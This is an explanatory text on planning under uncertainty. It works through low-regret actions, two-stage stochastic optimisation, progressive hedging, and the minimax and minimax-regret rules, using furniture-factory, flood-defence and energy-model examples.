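As a shortcut, planners often look for near-term actions that appear in all or most of the plans. In the WRI article, the economist Sandrine Mathy says that there are many such actions and that a country can take them without later regrets. The article's examples are household energy efficiency and renewable energy. Labriet, Kanudia and Loulou looked for such actions in *Climate mitigation under an uncertain technology future* (2012) by varying the probabilities of two contrasting outlooks for technology. Natural gas was among the most robust options across a broad range of probabilities, especially in China.

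The more recent *Exploring Low-Regret Energy System Transition Pathways with Modeling to Generate Alternatives* (2026) gives a reason for caution. It works out the best energy plan for each of seven price scenarios and then evaluates every plan in all seven. Five of the plans rely on a natural gas connection, and the other two rely on a hydrogen connection. In its worst scenario, each plan costs between 6.1 and 30.9 per cent more than the best plan for that scenario. A plan designed to minimise this worst-case excess reduces it to 2.2 per cent, and it is the only plan that builds both connections.

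Neither connection appears in all seven separate plans, so a list of actions shared by every plan would have left out both. A list of actions shared by most plans would have included only the gas connection. But the five-to-two majority reflects how many scenarios of each kind the modellers wrote, so it isn't evidence that gas is likely to be cheap. If the modellers had stopped after the first five scenarios, every plan would have used gas, and the check would have shown no disagreement about the connection.

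The check goes wrong most easily when the scenarios agree because they are too alike. To guard against this, a planner can ask what would have to happen for each action shared by all the plans to be a mistake. If the answer is plausible and none of the scenarios includes it, the set needs another scenario.

Agreement on totals is another warning sign, because scenarios can reach the same total by different means. Britain's National Energy System Operator published three pathways to net zero in 2025. IET's *Nuclear and SMRs to play important role in UK's decarbonised power grid* reports that annual emissions fall steeply in all three, potentially halving to around 200 million tonnes within a decade. But the pathways rely to different degrees on batteries, nuclear power, hydrogen and changes in how consumers behave. They may well conflict on the decisions a government has to make, such as which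 power stations and grid connections to build.

Plans with similar totals can differ in what makes up those totals. In the 2009 energy model, the four plans that Labriet and colleagues made for known climate sensitivities have almost the same electricity production in 2030, between 68 and 72 exajoules a year. Production from coal in those plans is 15, 15, 9 and 0 exajoules, so comparing only the totals would miss that one plan has closed every coal plant. National figures can also obscure differences between sectors. Lecocq, Hourcade and Ha-Duong (1998), in *Decision making under uncertainty and inertia constraints*, found that the best level of emission cuts differs between sectors, mainly because some change more slowly than others.

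The comparison should therefore focus on specific decisions, such as signing a contract or passing a regulation. *Identifying Dealbreakers and Robust Policies for the Energy Transition Amid Unexpected Events* (2025) comes closer to this than most studies. It compares the installed capacity of each technology in power, passenger transport and heating at each stage of the transition. It also reports how the decisions are correlated in 2035, 2040, 2045 and 2050. These correlations are useful because a technology that looks optional by itself may be essential in every plan that lacks some other technology.

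These comparisons cover only the scenarios in which the transition can succeed if planners know from the start what will happen. The other scenarios are left out, as the unreachable targets were in the study by Gasser and colleagues. The planner should list the omitted scenarios separately, since the remaining plans may agree about the next decade only because those scenarios are missing.

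## Combining the scenarios when they can be weighted

When scenarios recommend different actions for the next decade, a planner who can weight them can calculate which first step has the lowest weighted average cost. Planning for one scenario at a time takes less work, but a near-term policy built from the separate plans can miss the best first step. This can happen whether the planner adopts the plan for the most likely scenario, averages all the plans, or keeps only the actions they share, as the example of a small furniture factory shows.

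### A factory that needs its unprofitable chairs

Higle and Wallace (2003), in *Sensitivity Analysis and Uncertainty in Linear Programming*, adapt a textbook problem about the Dakota Furniture Company. A desk costs $42.40 in lumber and labour and sells for $60. A table costs $27.80 and sells for $40. A chair costs $10.60 and sells for $10, so Dakota loses 60 cents on each one. There are three scenarios for demand:

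| Demand | Probability | Desks | Tables | Chairs | Best profit if Dakota knows the demand |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.3 | 50 | 20 | 200 | 1,124 |
| Most likely | 0.4 | 150 | 110 | 225 | 3,982 |
| High | 0.3 | 250 | 250 | 500 | 7,450 |

If Dakota knew the demand, it would make every desk and table it could sell and no chairs, whatever the level of demand.

Now suppose Dakota has to finish production before it knows the demand, and can't sell the surplus later. These are the average profits from several production plans. Higle and Wallace calculated the last one, and the others can be calculated from their prices.

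| How Dakota chooses its production | Desks | Tables | Average profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adopt the plan for the most likely demand | 150 | 110 | 1,102 |
| Adopt the plan for high demand | 250 | 250 | −3,550 |
| Average the three plans | 150 | 125 | 865 |
| Keep only what the three plans share | 50 | 20 | 1,124 |
| Plan for all three scenarios together | 50 | 110 | 1,142 |

In this example, though not in general, averaging the plans gives the same result as planning for average demand. The average plan earns 865 on average and loses 6,035 if demand is low. Its calculated profit is 4,165 because the calculation assumes that Dakota sells everything it makes.

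The best plan combines the number of desks from the low-demand plan with the number of tables from the plan for the most likely scenario. Dakota has a 70 per cent chance of selling a 51st desk, so that desk brings in $42 on average but costs $42.40. A 21st table also has a 70 per cent chance of selling, but it brings in $28 on average and costs $27.80. Dakota should therefore make 50 desks and 110 tables. This earns only $18 more than the shared plan, so keeping what the plans share works well here.

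It works much less well if Dakota has to buy only its lumber and labour in advance, and can decide what to make once it knows the demand. The best purchase is then enough for 80 desks and 110 tables. If demand is at its most likely level or high, Dakota makes exactly those and earns 2,750. If demand is low, it makes 50 desks, 20 tables and 200 chairs, and loses 650. The average profit is 1,730.

Dakota has already paid for the materials by the time it makes the chairs, so the full $10 price of each chair adds to its profit. When demand is low, the chairs bring in 2,000 and cut the loss from 2,650 to 650. Without them, the same purchase would earn an average of 1,130, less than the 1,142 from the cautious plan. The chairs make the larger purchase worthwhile, but none of the three separate plans includes them. Buying materials only for what those plans share would earn an average of 1,124,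 about a third less than Dakota could earn.

Planners often use sensitivity analysis, changing one input at a time to see whether the best plan changes. Raising the price of a chair to $11 would make chairs profitable and change Dakota's plan. But no change in the demand figures would lead Dakota to make chairs, because each test assumes that the factory knows the demand. More generally, Wallace (2000), in *Decision Making Under Uncertainty*, pointed out that a plan can remain best over a wide range of inputs without being the best plan for someone who doesn't know the inputs. Similarly, near-term actions that appear in every scenario-specific plan may be sensible, but a good hedge can include an action that appears in none of those plans.

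### One first step and many continuations

The calculation that finds the chairs is called two-stage optimisation. It has one set of variables for the first step and a separate set of later variables for each scenario. If p(s) is the weight of scenario s, the weights add up to one, and C(a, s) is again the cost of first step a in scenario s, the planner chooses a to minimise

p(1)C(a, 1) + p(2)C(a, 2) + … + p(n)C(a, n).

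When Dakota buys materials first, its model has one set of purchases, three sets of production quantities and three sets of sales. When it also has to make the furniture first, the model has only one set of production quantities. That is the only difference between the two versions, but it lowers the average profit from 1,730 to 1,142. The planner therefore has to decide carefully what people will know when they make each decision.

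Recent energy models differ in which decisions can adapt to the scenario. *Exploring Low-Regret Energy System Transition Pathways with Modeling to Generate Alternatives* uses one investment plan for all scenarios and lets only the operation of the system adapt, such as when to charge storage or buy energy from outside. *Benders Decomposition with Partial Non-Anticipativity Relaxation for Multi-Stage Stochastic Clean Energy Transition* also lets later investments adapt. Its case study plans electricity and heat for the campus of Middle East Technical University, where solar panels and batteries may improve quickly or slowly. The first investments are the same in every scenario. The timing and mix of later equipment depend on how the technology has developed, although heat pumps appear at every stage. A model that fixes the later investments is easier to solve, but it probably overstates the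 cost of poor first investments, since a real campus could revise its later ones.

The engineers' cost table for the flood city already includes the later corrections, so the costs only need to be weighted. If p is the probability that the sea rises fast, the average costs in billions are 10 + 100p for small works, 25 + 30p for medium works and 50 − 10p for large works.

| Probability of a fast rise | Small works | Medium works | Large works |
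|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 20 | 28 | 49 |
| 0.3 | 40 | 34 | 47 |
| 0.5 | 60 | 40 | 45 |
| 0.8 | 90 | 49 | 42 |

Medium works are cheapest on average if the probability of a fast rise is between about 21 and 63 per cent. A council member who puts that probability at 25 per cent and one who puts it at 60 per cent should therefore both vote for medium works.

The most likely scenario can be a poor guide. If a fast rise has a probability of 0.3, a slow rise is more than twice as likely. But the small works that suit a slow rise cost 6 billion more on average than medium works, because they lead to a bill of 110 billion if the rise is fast.

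### What a forecast would be worth

With a perfect forecast, the city would pay 10 billion if the sea rose slowly and 40 billion if it rose fast. At even odds that averages 25 billion, compared with 40 billion for medium works. The difference of 15 billion is the value of perfect information, the most the city should pay to learn which scenario will occur before it builds. This value stays at 15 billion across the range of odds where medium works are the best choice, because they cost 15 billion more than the right choice in either scenario. Outside that range it falls, and it reaches zero when the city is already certain which scenario will occur. Real research would be worth less because it would give only a partial answer.

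A second quantity, the value of the stochastic solution, measures how much the planner gains by solving the scenarios jointly. To calculate it, the planner usually makes a plan for average conditions, fixes its first step, and works out the average cost when later decisions adapt to each scenario. The value is that cost minus the average cost of the joint plan. The flood table has no column for an average rise, but the city can make a similar comparison using the better of its two scenario-specific first steps. At even odds, that is large works, with an average cost of 45 billion, so planning jointly saves 5 billion.

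Joint planning is worth 277 to Dakota (1,142 minus 865) if Dakota must fix its production in advance. If it can choose its products later, materials bought for average demand would earn 1,545 on average, and the gain from joint planning falls to 185. The value of perfect information also falls, from 3,023 to 2,435, because being able to switch products partly replaces a forecast.

*Power System Transition Planning* (2025) reports the same measure for a power system. The plan made for expected values has an average cost of 15.73 billion dollars and the joint plan 13.56 billion, so ignoring the uncertainty adds 2.17 billion, or 16 per cent. The study then fixes each plan's investments and recalculates the operating costs in 144 representative cases, and again in 10,000 new ones. The plan for expected values does much worse in both tests, mainly because of higher operating costs and the penalties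 for cutting off customers or wasting power. The modellers chose the size of those penalties, so the 16 per cent depends partly on their choice. The new cases are drawn from historical demand, so they test how the plans handle unfamiliar demand better than they test how the plans handle unfamiliar long-run conditions.

### Progressive hedging

The joint problem can become very large. Labriet and colleagues needed about 80 minutes to solve their energy model with four scenarios and 440 minutes with eight. Rockafellar and Wets designed a method called progressive hedging, which reaches the joint answer by solving the scenarios separately, many times over:

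1. Find the best plan for each scenario.
2. Average the first steps, using the scenario weights.
3. Solve each scenario again, with an added charge for departing from the average.
4. Work out the new average, raise or lower each scenario's charge, and repeat until the first steps agree and the average has stopped moving.

The charge has two parts. If x is the first step and x̄ is the current average, the planner minimises, for each scenario,

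f(x) + wx + (r/2)(x − x̄)²

where f(x) is the scenario's own cost. The squared term discourages large departures, and the planner chooses r to set its strength. The price w begins at zero. After each round, the planner adds r(x − x̄) to it, using the new average, so it builds up for as long as a scenario keeps departing in the same direction. In a problem with several stages, the planner averages the decisions within each scenario bundle.

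Suppose the flood city could build a wall of any height. Its cost above the unavoidable minimum, in billions, is (x − 2)² if the sea rises slowly and 3(x − 6)² if it rises fast, where x is the height in metres. The two scenarios have equal weights, and r is 2. The best height in each round is:

| Round | If the sea rises slowly | If it rises fast | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate plans | 2.00 | 6.00 | 4.00 |
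| 1 | 3.00 | 5.50 | 4.25 |
| 2 | 3.75 | 5.25 | 4.50 |
| 3 | 4.25 | 5.13 | 4.69 |
| 4 | 4.56 | 5.06 | 4.81 |
| Eventually | 5.00 | 5.00 | 5.00 |

A 4-metre wall, the average of the separate plans, costs 8 billion on average, while a 5-metre wall costs 6 billion. The average is too low because it leaves out the cost of being wrong, and the same error costs three times as much if the sea rises fast. Rockafellar and Wets explain that averaging the plans solves a different problem, in which each scenario can keep its own plan as long as the plans average out to the chosen policy, which is impossible for a city building a single wall.

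The price w ends at −6 for a slow rise and +6 for a fast one. If the city had planned a 5-metre wall and then learned that the sea was rising fast, raising the wall slightly would save money at a rate of 6 billion per metre. If it learned that the sea was rising slowly, lowering the wall slightly would save money at the same rate. Rockafellar and Wets call these information prices because they measure what hindsight would be worth.

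Rockafellar and Wets prove that the method converges to the best joint policy, along with the corresponding multipliers (shadow prices), when the problem is convex and has a solution. Convex means roughly that each additional unit never costs less than the one before, and that any mixture of two permitted plans is also permitted. The scenario problems don't have to be solved exactly in each round, provided the errors shrink quickly enough. Many planning decisions aren't convex. For example, a government can't build 0.4 of a power station. For such problems, they could show only that if the method converges (an assumption they marked with a question mark) and each scenario's solution is the best within some fixed distance, then the result satisfies the usual conditions for a local optimum.

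The method can also be slow. *Progressive Hedging*, a tutorial for the open-source optimisation package JuMP, takes more than 200 rounds to solve a small problem with ten scenarios and one first-step variable. For about the first 60 rounds, the scenarios agree almost perfectly while their common answer is still far from the final one. The planner therefore has to check both that the scenarios agree and that the average has stopped moving. The tutorial describes the best way to adjust r as an open question.

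A planner who runs out of time can stop early and use the latest average as the single first step, although this may break a constraint in some scenarios.

### A hedge for the world's energy system

Labriet and colleagues solved a two-stage problem for the whole world with their 2009 model, which has 15 regions and several thousand technologies. It looks for the cheapest way to keep warming below 2.5°C when nobody learns the climate sensitivity until 2040. (A limit of 3°C turned out to be cheap to meet, and 2°C extremely expensive.) These are the carbon prices, in dollars a tonne of carbon dioxide:

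| Climate sensitivity | Weight | Separate plan, 2021–2039 | Hedge, 2021–2039 | Separate plan, 2040–2060 | Hedge, 2040–2060 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5°C | 0.25 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| 3°C | 0.45 | 1 | 10 | 2 | 0 |
| 5°C | 0.15 | 4 | 10 | 12 | 11 |
| 8°C | 0.15 | 28 | 10 | 84 | 176 |

These results are too old to use as current carbon prices, but the pattern is still informative. The weighted average of the separate prices for 2021–2039 is about 5 dollars, half the hedge price. The plan for a sensitivity of 3°C, the most likely value, has a price of 1 dollar. The 5°C plan is closest to the hedge overall, but its price is less than half the hedge price.

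The difference comes from the prices after 2040. Cuts made before 2040 replace cuts that might otherwise be needed later, so they are worth roughly what the later cuts will cost on average, discounted to the present. The weighted average of the hedge's four prices for 2040–2060 is 28 dollars, nearly all of it from the 8°C case. Discounting 28 dollars over 20 years at 5 per cent, the rate the study uses for its total costs, gives about 10.6 dollars, close to the 10 in the table.

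The hedge still leaves the world poorly prepared for a climate sensitivity of 8°C. If governments learn that the sensitivity is that high, the carbon price jumps from 10 to 176 dollars, about twice what it would have been if they had known all along. If they learn that it is 1.5 or 3°C, the price falls to zero and some of the early cuts were unnecessary.

Labriet and colleagues measure each strategy's cost as the present value of the loss to producers and consumers, compared with having no climate limit. With perfect foresight, the loss is zero for a sensitivity of 1.5°C, 43 billion dollars for 3°C, 580 billion for 5°C and 3,353 billion for 8°C. The weighted average is 610 billion, and the 8°C case accounts for about four fifths of it. The hedge loses 820 billion on average, so perfect information would be worth 210 billion. Learning the sensitivity in 2020 instead of 2040 would save 159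 billion, three quarters of that amount. Labriet and colleagues suggest that such calculations could help governments decide how much to spend on climate research.

The study gives no value for planning jointly, because it doesn't continue each separate plan past 2040 under the other sensitivities.

They also identify what they call super-hedging actions, which the hedge uses more than any of the separate plans. Dakota's chairs are an action of this kind. Their examples include electricity from renewable sources and cuts in methane emissions, and their conclusion names hydropower in particular. But their figures for 2030, before the resolution date, don't support the claim about hydropower, since the hedge produces 17 exajoules a year from it and the 8°C plan produces 25. Electricity from oil and gas is a clearer case, because the hedge produces 36 exajoules from them in 2030 and the separate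 plans produce between 29 and 34. A likely reason is that the hedge closes most coal plants but builds fewer dams than the 8°C plan, so more of the replacement electricity has to come from gas.

All these results treat a dollar lost in a disaster the same as a dollar lost in a good year. Labriet and colleagues think average cost is a suitable guide only when the possible losses fall within a fairly narrow range. Losses that run from zero to 3,353 billion do not meet that condition. Higle and Wallace make a similar point with two investments that both average zero, though most people clearly prefer one to the other. One never gains or loses, and the other has a 70 per cent chance of losing 300 and a 30 per cent chance of gaining 700.

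A cautious planner can keep the same weights but add a penalty for scenarios that cost more than average. The version that Labriet and colleagues describe adds λ times the average overshoot to the average cost. Overshoot is the amount by which a scenario's cost exceeds the average, and it is zero for scenarios that cost less. At even odds, medium works have an average cost of 40 billion and an average overshoot of 7.5 billion, because there is a one-half chance that the sea rises fast and they cost 15 billion more than their average. Large works have an average cost of 45 billion and an average overshoot of 2.5 billion. The two options tie when λ is 1, and a more cautious city, which would use a higher λ, should build large works. People who agree on the odds can therefore disagree about the first step if they differ in how much they fear a bad outcome.

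### Power stations and an unknown emissions cap

Morris, Srikrishnan and colleagues (2018), in *Hedging Strategies*, ask how much of America's new electricity generation should be carbon-free before anyone knows how strictly a future government will limit emissions. Their model covers the whole American economy in two stages, 2015–2020 and 2025–2030. At the start of the second stage, the government announces a cap that is equally likely to require any cut from zero to 40 per cent in the power sector's total emissions over 2015–2030.

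Non-carbon generation costs 50 per cent more than conventional generation in the model, an assumption based on 2015 estimates that included solar power at 17.5 cents a kilowatt-hour. Its share of new generation can rise by at most 30 percentage points between the stages, since builders need time to train staff and adapt the grid. Morris and colleagues compare four ways of choosing the first step:

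| Way of choosing the first step | Non-carbon share of new generation | First-stage emission cut | Average cost (billion dollars) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore the future cap | 5% | 0% | 256 |
| Plan for the average cap | 5% | 8% | 181 |
| Plan for the strictest cap | 50% | 24% | 179 |
| Plan for all the caps jointly | 20% | 15% | 134 |

Planning for the average cap costs 35 per cent more than planning jointly. Planning for the strictest cap costs about the same as planning for the average one, although the two plans start very differently.

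The hedge leans towards non-carbon generation because one possible mistake costs more than the other. If the country has built mostly fossil-fuel plants and the cap is strict, it has to leave some of them idle and pay for replacements. If it has built wind farms or nuclear plants and there is no cap, it has overspent, but they are cheap to run and it keeps using them. Ignoring the future and then meeting the strictest cap reduces consumption by 0.9 per cent, compared with 0.2 per cent for preparing for the strictest cap and then having none.

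Morris and colleagues repeated the calculation with five sets of weights. All five had the same average cap, a 20 per cent cut, but some put most of the weight near that average and others near the extremes. The best non-carbon share rose from 5 per cent with the most concentrated weights to 29 per cent with the most spread out, so a planner could not choose the share from the average cap alone.

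Natural gas fell from 75 to 47 per cent of new generation, while coal's share rose slightly. Gas suits a moderate cap, so when a moderate cap is unlikely, the best mix has less gas and more of what suits each extreme. The middle option is therefore not always the best hedge, although it was for the flood city.

### The objection that the weights are invented

Any result of this kind depends on the chosen weights. Labriet and colleagues took theirs from the Energy Modeling Forum, which had set common values so that researchers could compare their models. Climate sensitivities of 5 and 8°C together have 30 per cent of the weight, yet both lie above the range of 1.5 to 4.5°C that, by the researchers' own account, people commonly quoted until a few years earlier. Cutting the weight of the 8°C case from 0.15 to 0.05 and giving the difference to the 3°C case would lower the average loss with perfect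 foresight from 610 billion dollars to about 280 billion. Morris and colleagues admit that there is "no objective source" of probabilities for a future emissions cap, which depends on politics as well as science.

Some weights are better supported. In *Exercises in hedging against extreme consequences of global change*, Yohe (1996) used surveys of experts to estimate the chance of an unusually sensitive climate or unusually severe damage. For emissions, he grouped 81 combinations of uncertain factors, such as population growth, into seven scenarios and weighted each scenario by the total probability of its combinations. With the uncertainty resolved by 2020, hedging against the extreme outcomes roughly doubled the best near-term carbon price. But the probabilities of the underlying factors were subjective, and surveying experts doesn't remove the difficulty Lempert and Schlesinger raised,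 that a society contains many people with different expectations.

The planner often doesn't need to know the weights exactly. Rockafellar and Wets say that weights need not be "hard data", and that a planner can vary them to see how much the problem changes. The council can work backwards from the flood table. Anyone who wants small works to keep average costs down has to argue that the chance of a fast rise is below 21 per cent, and anyone who wants large works has to argue that it is above 63 per cent. Those claims are easier to debate than whether the chance is 35 or 40 per cent.

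How much the weights matter also depends on recourse. When Morris and colleagues let the non-carbon share rise by 70 rather than 30 percentage points between the stages, the best first-stage share was 5 per cent for all five sets of weights. If the country can correct course that quickly, people who disagree about future politics can still agree on what to build now. A planner might therefore learn more by studying how fast the industry could expand than by refining the odds of a strict cap.

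Working backwards becomes harder with more scenarios. With two, the decision depends on a single probability, but with four climate sensitivities there are three weights to vary, and each new combination means solving the model again. Varying the weights also can't make up for a missing scenario, which in effect has a weight of zero. The effect of equal weights depends on how the planner divided up the future, so they aren't a neutral choice. If the flood city splits its fast scenario into "fast" and "very fast" and gives all three scenarios the same weight, the chance of at least a fast rise goes from one half to two thirds. That is enough to move the decision from medium to large works, even if the costs in both new scenarios are the same as in the original fast one.

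Defenders of weights sometimes add that every choice implies some weights. A council that builds small works is acting as if the probability of a fast rise were below 21 per cent. This is worth pointing out to the council, but it doesn't prove that the council believes it, because the council may have chosen by a rule that doesn't use probabilities.

Sometimes the disagreement is too wide for any of this to help. Suppose one glaciologist puts the chance of a fast rise at one in twenty and another puts it at one in two. Under the first estimate, small works are best, and medium works would waste 11.5 billion on average. Under the second, medium works are best, and small works would waste an average of 20 billion. Averaging the two estimates gives 27.5 per cent, which favours medium works, but neither the first glaciologist nor a taxpayer who believes her has any reason to accept that average.

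## Choosing by worst case or by regret

Some decision rules use only the costs, so the council can choose systematically even if people can't agree on the odds of a fast rise.

To follow the worst-case rule, also called minimax, a planner finds the highest cost that each first step could lead to, then takes the first step whose highest cost is lowest. With C(a, s) again as the cost of first step a in scenario s, the planner chooses a to minimise

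max over s of C(a, s).

The minimax-regret rule, which the statistician Leonard Savage published in 1951, applies the same procedure to regret. The regret of first step a in scenario s is

R(a, s) = C(a, s) − min over b of C(b, s),

where b runs through all the first steps on offer. The planner chooses a to minimise the highest R(a, s). These are the results for the flood works, in billions:

| Works | Cost, slow rise | Cost, fast rise | Highest cost | Regret, slow rise | Regret, fast rise | Highest regret |
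|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 10 | 110 | 110 | 0 | 70 | 70 |
| Medium | 25 | 55 | 55 | 15 | 15 | 15 |
| Large | 50 | 40 | 50 | 40 | 0 | 40 |

Under the worst-case rule, the city builds large works, which never cost more than 50 billion. Under the regret rule, it builds medium works, which never cost more than 15 billion above the best option for whichever scenario occurs. Choosing large works over medium ones lowers the highest possible cost by only 5 billion, but the city pays an extra 25 billion if the sea rises slowly.

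### What each rule assumes

Both rules ignore how likely the scenarios are. If a fast rise is on the list of scenarios, it has the same effect on the choice whether its chance is one in two or one in a million.

The worst-case rule suits a planner who could not survive the highest cost, such as a town that would go bankrupt. Anderson and Zachary (2022), in *Minimax decision rules for planning under uncertainty*, call it an extreme form of risk aversion. The rule's choice also depends on costs that the decision can't change. Suppose a slow rise coincides with a recession that costs the city 20 billion whatever it builds. Large works would then cost 70 billion in the slow scenario, and the worst-case rule would favour medium works.

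Such costs cancel out under the regret rule, which compares options only within a scenario, so planners don't have to estimate them. Anderson and Zachary give the example of planning Britain's power stations without knowing how many homes will burn hydrogen for heat. The number of power stations doesn't affect the cost of building the hydrogen network, so a planner using the regret rule can ignore that cost, while one using the worst-case rule has to estimate it. The regret rule suits planners whom others will judge with hindsight. It also suits public bodies that have to show they favoured nobody, since it is a fixed procedure with no probabilities to dispute.

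Clarke (2015), in *Climate policy decisions under uncertainty*, shows how much the rules can differ. In his example, cutting emissions costs C and severe climate change costs L. The cuts may prevent the loss, prove unnecessary, or fail, in which case the world pays both C and L. Because failure is the worst outcome, under the worst-case rule the world should not cut emissions if there is any chance that the cuts will fail. Under the regret rule, it should cut emissions if L is more than 2C. A failed attempt has a regret of only C, because the loss would have happened anyway. Minimising average cost would give the same answer if the chance that the cuts are both needed and effective were one half, so a planner who uses the regret rule here acts, perhaps unknowingly, as if it were.

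Anderson and Zachary also compared the rules on tables of random costs between 0 and 1, with three options and two equally likely scenarios. The average cost was 0.343 under the worst-case rule and 0.329 under the regret rule. Minimising average cost directly would give 0.325, so ignoring the odds does little harm in this test. But the even odds favour a rule that treats the scenarios alike.

A planner can also measure regret as a percentage of the best possible cost, as *Exploring Low-Regret Energy System Transition Pathways with Modeling to Generate Alternatives* does. In the flood table, medium works still have the lowest maximum regret, but only narrowly, at 150 per cent compared with 175 per cent for small works. Their percentage is high because their regret of 15 billion is measured against a best possible cost of only 10 billion.

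### An option that nobody chooses

Suppose the engineers add a fourth option, moving the waterfront districts inland. Relocation costs the city 100 billion if the sea rises slowly but 10 billion if it rises fast, because an outside fund repays the rest only in the fast case.

| Option | Cost, slow rise | Cost, fast rise | Regret, slow rise | Regret, fast rise | Highest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
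| Small works | 10 | 110 | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| Medium works | 25 | 55 | 15 | 45 | 45 |
| Large works | 50 | 40 | 40 | 30 | 40 |
| Relocation | 100 | 10 | 90 | 0 | 90 |

Under the regret rule, the city does not relocate, because it could regret that by 90 billion, but it now chooses large works instead of medium works. Large works still cost 25 billion more than medium works if the sea rises slowly and 15 billion less if it rises fast. But the lowest possible cost in the fast scenario has fallen from 40 to 10 billion, which adds 30 billion to the regret there for all three sizes of works.

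Average costs make the switch look odder still. Whenever a fast rise is likely enough to make large works cheaper on average than medium works, relocation is even cheaper. The city therefore switches to large works just when there is no longer any probability of a fast rise at which they are the single cheapest option on average.

This fault is called menu dependence, or a failure of the "independence of irrelevant alternatives". The worst-case rule doesn't have it. Relocation's highest cost is 100 billion and that of large works is 50 billion, so large works remain the choice.

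Menu dependence also lets people manipulate the result. Anderson and Zachary show that adding a suitable extra option can make any option win if it is the single cheapest in some scenario. Small works are cheapest if the sea rises slowly. A builder who wants the contract for them could propose reclaiming land from the harbour, which would earn the city 50 billion if the sea rises slowly and cost it 150 billion if it rises fast. With reclamation added, the highest regrets are 70 billion for small works, 75 billion for medium, 100 billion for large and 110 billion for reclamation. The city would then choose small works because they have the lowest maximum regret.

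Britain's electricity system operator, National Grid, has used the regret rule to choose which grid projects to start each year, so the risk is practical. In one of Anderson and Zachary's examples, a planner choosing among projects X, Y and Z builds only Y, but builds both X and Y if nobody proposes Z. The firm behind X loses its contract because Z was proposed, even though Z is never built.

Comparing the options two at a time doesn't help, because the comparisons can go round in a circle. These costs are an example:

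| Option | Scenario 1 | Scenario 2 | Scenario 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Y | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Z | 1 | 0 | 2 |

Under the regret rule, Y beats X, Z beats Y, and X beats Z. If a committee compares two options and then compares the winner with the third, the third always wins.

Defenders of regret reply that an option can matter without being chosen. Regret measures how far a choice falls short of what was possible, and relocation changes what is possible. If the city builds medium works and the sea rises fast, it will have paid 45 billion more than it had to. Anderson and Zachary summarise eight axioms by Jörg Stoye that only the regret rule satisfies. Under one of them, a new option must not change the choice among the old ones if, in every scenario, some old option is at least as good. Relocation doesn't meet that condition, because it is the best option if the sea rises fast.

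Anderson and Zachary also prove a result that helps the defenders. If a rule combines regrets in a continuous way and never counts a higher regret as an improvement, it can avoid menu dependence only by minimising average cost for some set of probabilities. So a planner who wants to use regret but can't justify any probabilities has to accept menu dependence.

The reply explains why the council should care about the 45 billion. It is less convincing about the switch to large works, since relocation did not change how large and medium works compare. A council that uses the rule should at least agree on the list of options before anyone calculates regrets, then repeat the calculation leaving out each rejected option in turn. It could also measure each option against the median cost in a scenario instead of the lowest, which Anderson and Zachary suggest to make rigging harder. In the flood example,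 using the median leads to medium works whether or not relocation or reclamation is on the list.

### Plans that the city would later drop

Both rules can also lead a planner to adopt a plan and then abandon it at the resolution date. The simplest reason is that they rank plans only by their highest cost or regret. Large works cost 50 billion if the sea rises slowly and 40 billion, with the best later correction, if it rises fast. Under the worst-case rule, a plan that also spends 9 billion on unnecessary pumping stations in the fast scenario is just as good, because it costs 49 billion there and its highest cost is still 50 billion. Once the tide gauges show a fast rise, the city will cancel the pumps.

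Computer models produce such plans too. Labriet and colleagues describe a case in which no plan could bring the highest regret below 3,311 million dollars. The model's plan had exactly that regret in every scenario, though its regret could have been much lower in some of them. They advise keeping only the first step from such a calculation and then working out the best continuation for each scenario. *Exploring Low-Regret Energy System Transition Pathways with Modeling to Generate Alternatives* instead adds the average regret, with a weight of one thousandth, to the quantity it minimises, so that among plans with the same highest regret the model picks the one with the lowest average.

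The regret rule can also lead to a real change of mind when the city learns only part of the answer. Suppose there are again three scenarios, and after ten years the gauges can rule out a slow rise but can't tell fast from very fast. A city that began with medium works can then add higher walls or a harbour barrier. The total costs, in billions, are:

| Plan | Fast rise | Very fast rise |
|---|---|---|
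| Medium works, then higher walls | 55 | 95 |
| Medium works, then a harbour barrier | 65 | 80 |
| Large works from the start | 40 | 75 |

At the start, the city measures regret against large works, the best plan in both of these scenarios. Higher walls have regrets of 15 and 20 billion, and the barrier has regrets of 25 and 5 billion, so the city plans to build higher walls. Ten years later, it can no longer begin with large works, so it compares only the other two plans. The walls now have regrets of 0 and 15 billion, and the barrier has regrets of 10 and 0 billion, so the city builds the barrier. None of the costs has changed, and nobody has learned whether the rise will be fast or very fast. The choice changes because large works are no longer an option, which is an example of menu dependence over time.

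The city could avoid the reversal by continuing to measure regret against large works, but then what it builds next would depend on an option it gave up ten years ago. It could also predict that it will change its mind and plan for the barrier from the start. In this example it would still begin with medium works, but its highest regret would be 25 billion instead of 20 billion.

The worst-case rule can cause this kind of reversal if the planner knows some of the odds, but not if the planner treats all the scenarios alike and counts total costs. Suppose everyone agrees that a slow rise has a one-in-three chance, but nobody can say how the other two thirds divide between fast and very fast. After ten years, the gauges will show only whether the rise is very fast. If it isn't, the city must decide whether to sell some reserve land. Selling costs 30 billion if the rise is fast, and keeping the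 land costs 30 billion if the rise is slow. If the rise is very fast, the national government takes the land and the city pays nothing.

At first, keeping the land costs 10 billion on average, while selling it could cost up to 20 billion on average, so the city plans to keep it. Once the gauges rule out a very fast rise, the chance of a slow rise could be anything from one third to certainty. Keeping the land could now cost up to 30 billion on average, while selling it would still cost no more than 20 billion, so the city sells.

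### Who chooses the extreme scenarios

*Minimax Regret Strategies for Greenhouse Gas Abatement* (Loulou and Kanudia, working paper 1997, journal version 1999) applied the regret rule to an energy model of Québec. The province faced five possible targets for cutting emissions and learned which one applied in the fourth of the model's nine periods. The best strategy depended only on the strictest and loosest targets. Loulou and Kanudia found this by running the model, so it isn't a general proof.

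Zachary (2016), in *Least worst regret analysis for decision making under uncertainty*, proved that if the planner is choosing a single quantity and the cost curves are convex, two of the scenarios determine the answer under either rule. The others have no effect unless they become more extreme. Anderson and Zachary extended this to n quantities, for which at most n + 1 scenarios determine the answer.

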